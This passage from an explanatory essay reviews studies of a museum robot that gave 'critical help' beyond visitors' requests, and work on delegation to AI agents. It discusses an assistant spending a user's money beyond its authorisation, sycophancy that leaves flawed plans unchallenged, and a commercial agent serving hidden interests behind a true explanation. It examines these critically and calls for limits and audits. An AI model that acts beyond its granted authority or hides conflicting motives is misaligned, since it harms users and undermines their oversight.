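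The ratings averaged 3.0, but opinion was split. Judging by the percentages in the paper, four of the 15 people gave the lowest possible rating, four gave a 3, and seven gave a 4 or 5. Cantucci and Falcone count a 3 as positive and conclude that 73% of the group viewed the robot's choice favourably. If only 4s and 5s count as positive, the figure is just under half.

The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not assign people to the two kinds of help at random. The robot gave critical help to people whose favourite period had a lower relevance rating, and those people may have differed from the others in other ways. Participants also had to compare the recommendation with their own first choice, so the question measured their reaction to the change more than their enjoyment of the tour. The robot also asked about the quality of the artworks, but Cantucci and Falcone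 did not analyse the answers.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers also describes a pilot study with Nao and 26 people. A reviewer of *Collaborative Autonomy* found parts of the two papers quite similar, so it is safer to count them as one piece of evidence.

After the participants gave their ratings, the robot explained its choice and let them answer again. Only six did. The three who had received literal help kept their ratings, while two of the three who had received critical help raised theirs. These numbers are too small to show much, but *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of a robot that refused requests, also found that explaining helped. Trust fell by a similar amount at first whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but recovered better over time if it did. If people react to critical help in the same way, an explanation may matter more to someone who works with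 a robot every day than to a museum visitor who meets it once.

### A better tour and a less welcome decision

In *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), Cantucci, Marini and Falcone report an experiment with 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. They measured satisfaction with the tour separately from satisfaction with the robot's decision. Each visitor took two virtual tours, one based on literal help and one on critical help, in an order that varied between visitors.

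The literal tour contained the most relevant works from the visitor's chosen period. The critical tour could include highly relevant works from other periods and accounted for how much crowding the visitor would tolerate. The program simulated crowds by obscuring some of the artworks and playing background noise over the robot's descriptions.

After each tour, visitors rated the quality of the visit. They also rated the robot's choice in light of the artistic preferences they had expressed. The researchers expected critical help to raise both ratings. Critical help raised ratings of the visit by about 12% but lowered ratings of the choice by about 9%, as converted from the coefficients of their statistical models. It also surprised visitors more, by about three quarters of a point on a scale from −5 (strong negative surprise) to 5 (strong positive surprise).

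In the pilot, ratings of the recommendation were 31% lower after critical help than after literal help. The drop may have been smaller this time because the robot mixed other works in with the visitor's chosen period, whereas in the pilot it replaced the period altogether.

The improvement in the tour is less certain than the dissatisfaction with the choice. When the researchers separated visitors by order, only those who took the critical tour first rated it significantly higher than the literal one. The paper's discussion still describes the result as independent of order. Perhaps visitors tended to rate their first tour slightly higher, which would have increased the advantage of critical help in one group and cancelled it in the other, while leaving a real advantage on average.

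The 12% estimate also held visitors' satisfaction with the robot's choice constant. But critical help lowered that satisfaction, and less satisfied visitors tended to like the tour less, so the overall improvement was probably smaller than 12%. Avoiding simulated crowds also made the art easier to see and the descriptions easier to hear, which may account for some of the improvement.

Still, people can plausibly like a result but object to how the robot achieved it. Anna might enjoy a punctual journey on the 7:35 but resent that Ben changed her booking without asking. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to the risks of going beyond a request, such as misunderstandings and doubts.

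A robot can reduce these risks if it recognises when it understands the user poorly. In *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) studied a robot that learns how far to trust its own ability to perceive and model the user. They designed the experiment to show that the robot can keep users satisfied even as that ability gets worse. When in doubt, such a robot could fall back on literal help.

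### When an assistant may depart from a request

The museum robot's mistakes did little harm, since a visitor who disliked a tour could leave at any time. But an assistant that spends money or sends messages can do things its user cannot reverse. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which is about agents with this kind of power, Tomašev and colleagues distinguish "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification, from "open-ended delegation", in which it can break up an objective and pursue sub-goals. This closely resembles the distinction between closed and open delegation in the 1998 theory, which they cite.

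Their main addition, the transfer of authority and responsibility, follows the practice of human organisations, where the two normally go together. If AI delegation has no equivalent, it is hard to tell who is to blame when something goes wrong. They therefore want the client and contractor to agree in advance on the contractor's role, its boundaries and exactly how much autonomy it has. The contract should also cover monitoring and penalties for failure, and allow the parties to renegotiate when circumstances change.

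An agent's authority limits overhelp even when the extra help serves the client's plan. When Ben orders a taxi as well as booking the train, he serves Anna's plan, but he also spends her money. If she has authorised him only to buy train tickets, he may be free to choose the 7:35 but has to ask about the taxi, however useful it would be. This limit would also help to settle who is accountable. Anna accepts some risk of a bad choice of train when she lets Ben choose, but not the risk of paying for a taxi she doesn't need.

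The right boundary also depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on actions that can't be undone, so an agent could have more freedom to draft an email than to send one. By this standard, Ben could reserve a refundable seat on the 7:35 and tell Anna afterwards, but he should ask before giving up a ticket she can't get back.

For tasks in which success depends on preference, they recommend that a person specify what counts as good and give repeated feedback. A museum tour is such a task. The robot could have suggested Expressionism and let the visitor decide, which might have avoided some of the dissatisfaction with its choice. Neither museum study tested this, because the robot made the decision in both.

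Tomašev and colleagues also propose that a client delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and divide it further if not. What the client checks then determines whether critical help is possible. If Anna checks the action α, that Ben has booked the 8:05, then the 7:35 fails even when it is the better train. If she checks the result g, that she has a seat on a train that arrives in Milan in time, either train can pass. Checking the result gives the contractor more freedom, but the client has to know her purposes well enough to state them. If Anna forgets to mention that a colleague will be on the 8:05, Ben can book the 7:35, pass the check and still spoil her plan.

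An assistant could avoid many of these mistakes by asking first, but questions take time. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that for short, routine tasks, negotiating and checking can take more time and effort than the task is worth. If Ben asks about every seat, Anna may as well book her own tickets. They also warn that an AI agent may be reluctant to challenge a request, because of sycophancy or a bias towards following instructions. Anna therefore cannot assume her plan is sound just because Ben doesn't object.

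A contractor may also depart from a request for someone else's benefit. This is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when a person delegates a task to someone whose motives differ from their own. The museum robot considered the curators' goals as well as the visitor's, and Cantucci and Falcone assumed that the curators wanted to satisfy the visitor. A commercial assistant, though, may serve a company whose interests conflict with the user's. If Ben earned a commission on the 7:35, he could still justify the change by pointing out that the 8:05 was likely to be late.

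Anna could not detect such a motive from a single booking or an explanation that happened to be true. Tomašev and colleagues call for enforceable audits, partly because it is hard to tell incompetence from malice when nobody can see how an agent did a task. If Anna had a record of all Ben's bookings and the options he rejected, she could check whether he also changed trains when the only benefit was his commission.
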